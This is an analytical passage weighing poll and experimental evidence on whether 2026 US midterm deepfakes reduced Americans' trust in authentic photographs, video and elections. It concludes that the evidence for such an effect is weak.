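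Pollsters can't use the same method to measure the opposite mistake, which is dismissing a real recording as fake. A voter who decides a genuine video is AI and scrolls on will usually never learn otherwise. If a poll asked how often people had made this mistake, most of those who had made it would honestly answer "never".

The surveys published soon after election day did not fill this gap. The Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation asked 1,545 voters how they had experienced the campaign, and *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood, 2026) mainly described the results on outreach, social media and requests for money. On 4 December, *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (Roman, 2026) reported on a Connecticut poll that, like the pre-election polls, was about voters' concern. Some voters were concerned about the use of AI in the midterms.

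### Did people rely less on photographs and video?

One polling center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, has asked a relevant question more than once. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), it asked 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August how likely they were to consider information factual if it had certain characteristics, one of which was "You have seen a photograph or video of it". It had asked similar samples the same question in September 2020 and in the summer of 2024.

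The table compares photographs and video with four other reasons to accept information. "Likely" combines the answers "extremely" and "very" likely, and "unlikely" combines "not too" and "not at all" likely. Most other respondents answered "moderately likely".

| Reason to consider information factual | Likely, 2020 | Likely, 2024 | Likely, 2026 | Unlikely, 2020 | Unlikely, 2024 | Unlikely, 2026 |
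|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph or video they have seen | 34% | 33% | 29% | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| A basis in data | 66% | 62% | 60% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Verification by scientists | 63% | 53% | 49% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Verification by federal agencies | 26% | 29% | 19% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| Verification by the media | 18% | 15% | 17% | 43% | 48% | 42% |

The fall from 33% to 29% between 2024 and 2026 could be chance. If both polls were equally precise, the true change is between a fall of about nine points and a rise of about one. But the share who said a photograph or video was unlikely to persuade them rose from 18% in 2020 to 26% in 2026, a difference that sampling error would rarely produce. Half of this rise had happened by the summer of 2024, when campaigns had spent almost nothing on AI ads.

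The other rows serve as a rough comparison group, because deepfakes give people little reason to doubt a scientist or a data table. Since 2020, the share of Americans who would probably accept something because scientists had verified it has fallen by 14 points, nearly three times the fall for photographs and video. Americans therefore became harder to persuade with several kinds of evidence, and AI can't be the main reason for all of these declines. However, between 2024 and 2026 they became somewhat more willing to take the word of the media, friends and businesses, while more of them rejected photographs and video. This makes it less likely that the answers about video reflect only general distrust.

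These answers also have problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Respondents predicted their own reactions, and someone who says a video wouldn't persuade her may still be persuaded by one. The question also didn't distinguish authentic recordings from fakes. A sensible person should have relied on a video of unknown authenticity somewhat less in 2026 than in 2020, so part of the change may reflect better judgement.

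The poll can't have measured the effect of the autumn campaign, because its interviews ended on 10 August. That was six days before the doorbell camera filmed Randy Fine and two months before the false hospital story about James Talarico. Most of the spending on AI ads also came after the interviews. A 2028 edition could show whether the decline continued.

### Signs that point the other way

In the same 2026 poll, 30% of adults found it easy to know whether information about the coming election was true, down from 38% in 2024, and 37% found it difficult. The decline looks like evidence of damage from deepfakes. AP-NORC also reported that 43% had trouble telling whether what candidates said was true.

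But answers to other election questions shifted in the same way. The share who found it easy to get factual information about how to register to vote fell from 71% to 63%, and the share who found it easy to learn how to cast a ballot fell from 63% to 54%. The change from a presidential election in 2024 to a midterm in 2026 is a likelier reason than fake videos of candidates, which can hardly explain why people find it harder to learn how to register. Only 41% of adults were following elections and politics very closely in 2026, compared with 52% two years earlier, and people who pay less attention will find most questions about an election harder.

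When the center asked about information in general rather than the election, 36% said in 2024 that it was easy to know whether information was true, and 37% said so in 2026. If AI had badly shaken people's confidence in what they saw, this share should have fallen.

Trust in video platforms improved. The share of adults with little or no trust in what YouTube and similar sites told them about the government fell from 71% in 2020 to 63% in 2024 and 57% in 2026, while the share who used these sites for such information at least once a day rose from 19% to 31%. These answers don't contradict the decline in the table, because people can trust a favourite YouTube presenter without believing an anonymous clip. They suggest that attitudes to video depend heavily on who is showing it.

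### Suspected fakes and confidence in elections

Some of the evidence cited for a loss of trust concerns trust in elections, not in recordings. *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Labarre and Christoffersen, 2026) uses two surveys of American adults, conducted during and after the 2024 presidential election, with 1,003 and 1,059 respondents. In both, people who reported more frequent exposure to suspected synthetic campaign material had less confidence in the election.

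Seeing fakes may have reduced people's confidence, or low confidence may have made people more likely to report seeing fakes, because someone who already thinks the election is rigged has a reason to suspect that its videos are fake. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, suppose 400 distrust institutions, 600 do not, and seeing fakes has no effect on anyone's confidence. If the 400 are more likely to judge videos fake, the people who report seeing fakes will still be less confident on average.

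| | People | Often suspect AI | Confident in the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 400 | 50% | 30% |
| Trusting | 600 | 20% | 80% |

Of the 320 people who often suspect AI, 200 are distrustful and 120 are trusting, so 156 of them, or 49%, are confident in the election. Among the 680 who don't often suspect AI, 444, or 65%, are confident. The suspicious group is 16 points less confident even though the fakes had no effect. Researchers can compare people with similar levels of distrust, but this helps only to the extent that their survey measured distrust well. Heavy use of social media could produce the same pattern if it exposes people to both more AI content and more claims of fraud.

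The two surveys had different respondents, so the second makes it less likely that the association was a fluke, but it can't show whether anyone's suspicion rose before their confidence fell.

The surveys also asked about campaign material that people only suspected was fake, and some of it was probably authentic. Campaigns spent very little on AI ads in 2024, and *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which combined the browsing logs of 1,069 adults with surveys, found that the share visiting untrustworthy sites had continued to decline. The question about exposure to fakes therefore probably measured, in part, doubt about real content. Labarre and Christoffersen may have found that people who doubt real campaign material also doubt the election, but that would not show whether deepfakes cause either doubt.

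### What happens when researchers show people fakes

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published one of the first experiments on political deepfakes. They showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, which reveals that an actor supplied the voice, and others saw shortened versions with no hint that it was fake.

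Only about one in six participants believed that Obama had said what the video showed him saying. Many more were unsure, including over a third of those who saw a shortened version and just over a quarter of those who saw the full one. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media. Because the researchers randomly assigned only the videos, it is less clear that uncertainty caused the lower trust. They also measured trust in news on social media, not belief in a genuine recording.

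In two online experiments, published in 2022 as *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help participants spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to call the videos they watched fake, even when the videos were real. These results are the best evidence that the kind of fall in trust scholars fear can happen.

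In those experiments, a warning caused the doubt, not a deepfake. Voters in 2026 received many warnings. Axios, for example, ran Walker's article about the problem under the headline "Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you." If people did lose trust in authentic content, news coverage may have contributed as much as the fakes it described. But further warnings may have had little effect by then, because nearly everyone had already heard of deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues also measured belief soon after the warning, whereas a voter who read an alarming headline in September may have forgotten it by November.

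### Warnings and training that did less harm

Emma Hoes and colleagues published a broader test in 2024, with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tried three common remedies: fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information, but they also made accurate information seem less credible. The participants judged written claims, so the result may not apply to video.

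Other experiments show that this side effect is avoidable. In another 2024 study, Sacha Altay and colleagues gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged suspicion of false news, trust in reliable news, or both. Every version made people better at telling true news from false. The tips about reliable news raised belief in true stories, while the tips about false news mainly lowered belief in false ones.

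Training can also work for pictures. In 2025, Dominique Geissler and colleagues tested five ways of teaching 1,200 Americans to recognise AI-generated images, including written guidance, a game and practice with feedback. The best method improved people's ability to recognise fakes by 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. The improvement may not last. People who learn to look for misshapen hands will do worse when the next generator draws hands correctly, and they might then trust a fake more because it passes the test they learned.

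Warnings about election fraud claims have also had encouraging results. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters, some of whom read AI-written messages preparing them for common election rumors. The messages reduced belief in the rumors for at least a week and increased confidence in the election among supporters of both parties. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues also found that warning Americans about future false claims of fraud, while explaining how officials secure the vote, made them more confident in elections.

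Those messages gave people something to believe as well as something to doubt. A voter who learns how officials check ballots has a reason to trust the count, but learning only that any video could be fake provides no new reason to trust a real one. This difference may explain why Ternovski and colleagues found harm where others found benefits, though the studies also used different materials and measured different outcomes. Nobody has compared the two kinds of warning in a single experiment on political video.

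### Does lower trust change what people do?

An experiment in Germany, reported in 2025 by Filipe Campante and colleagues, suggests that people can say they are less trusting and still rely more on good sources. The researchers worked with the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung to give some of its readers an exercise that showed how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones.

The exercise made these readers more worried about misinformation and reduced their trust in news, including their own newspaper, by about 0.1 standard deviations. But it also increased their daily visits to the newspaper's site by 2.5%, and five months later about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions than in the group that had not done the exercise.

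The researchers' explanation is that a careful newspaper becomes more valuable when readers can't check pictures for themselves. These subscribers had already chosen a source they thought reliable, so they were probably more likely than most people to respond this way. Someone who gets political news from strangers' accounts might respond to the same exercise by giving up on news altogether. Still, the experiment shows that answers to a question about trust can be a misleading guide to behavior. A poll of these readers would have found a loss of trust, but the newspaper's own data showed that they were reading more of it.

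### How much can the 2026 deepfakes explain?

Almost all of the decline in Americans' trust in the news media happened before AI could have caused it. In the 1970s, about 70% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media. By 2016, the year before the word "deepfake" appeared, only 32% did, and in 2025 the figure was 28%.

More recently, trust in news has barely changed. In AP-NORC's polls, 24% of adults had a lot of trust in what the national television networks told them about the government in 2020, and 22% did in both 2024 and 2026. Trust in national newspapers was also flat. Over those six years, deepfakes went from a curiosity to something any campaign could make. AI may have lowered trust while something else raised it, but it isn't obvious what would have raised it.

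The share of adults with a lot of trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics fell from 22% in 2024 to 13% in 2026. It fell by at least as much for information about abortion, the environment and jobs. A new administration took office between the two polls, and its conduct explains the lower trust in official job figures much better than campaign videos do.

Partisanship also affects confidence in elections. Connecticut Public's *Americans are split on wanting the National Guard to monitor voting* (2026) quoted Paul Gronke, an expert on election administration at Reed College, as saying that trust was declining across the political spectrum, whereas a few years earlier it had declined mostly among Republicans. Democrats worried most about voter suppression and misleading information, and Republicans about fraud. An early 2026 report by the Yankelovich Center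 at the University of California, San Diego, found that 64% of Democrats, 65% of Republicans and 57% of independents trusted officials to count the midterm votes accurately. Most of the year's AI ads appeared after that report, so low confidence in a later survey could be linked to them only if it had fallen from these levels.

Stanford law professor Nate Persily told Walker that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". His claim is more plausible than the claim that deepfakes started the decline, but harder to test. If trust was already falling by a point a year, researchers would have to show that it fell faster where people encountered more deepfakes.

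Even a proven fall in trust in video would not show that political deepfakes caused it. By 2026 people were seeing AI-generated animals, disasters and celebrities in their feeds every day, and an ordinary user probably saw far more of these than political deepfakes. Being fooled by a video of a rabbit on a trampoline teaches people that realistic video can be fake, just as being fooled by a campaign ad does. Comparing states with many AI campaign ads to states with few would help separate the effect of the ads, because the animal videos reach both.

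The evidence that the 2026 deepfakes reduced trust in authentic content is therefore weak. Americans probably became somewhat less willing to accept a photograph or video as proof between 2020 and 2026, and warnings about deepfakes may have contributed, since experiments show that such warnings can make people doubt real videos. But half of that change came before the end of 2024, the most recent part is small enough to be due to chance, and the poll that measured it ended before the campaign's busiest months. Trust in video is unlikely to have collapsed completely by August 2026, since 73% of adults in that poll still said that seeing a photograph or video would make them at least moderately likely to consider information factual. Trust may have fallen by a smaller amount during the autumn, and a research team that showed voters genuine clips before and during the campaign could still establish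 whether it did.
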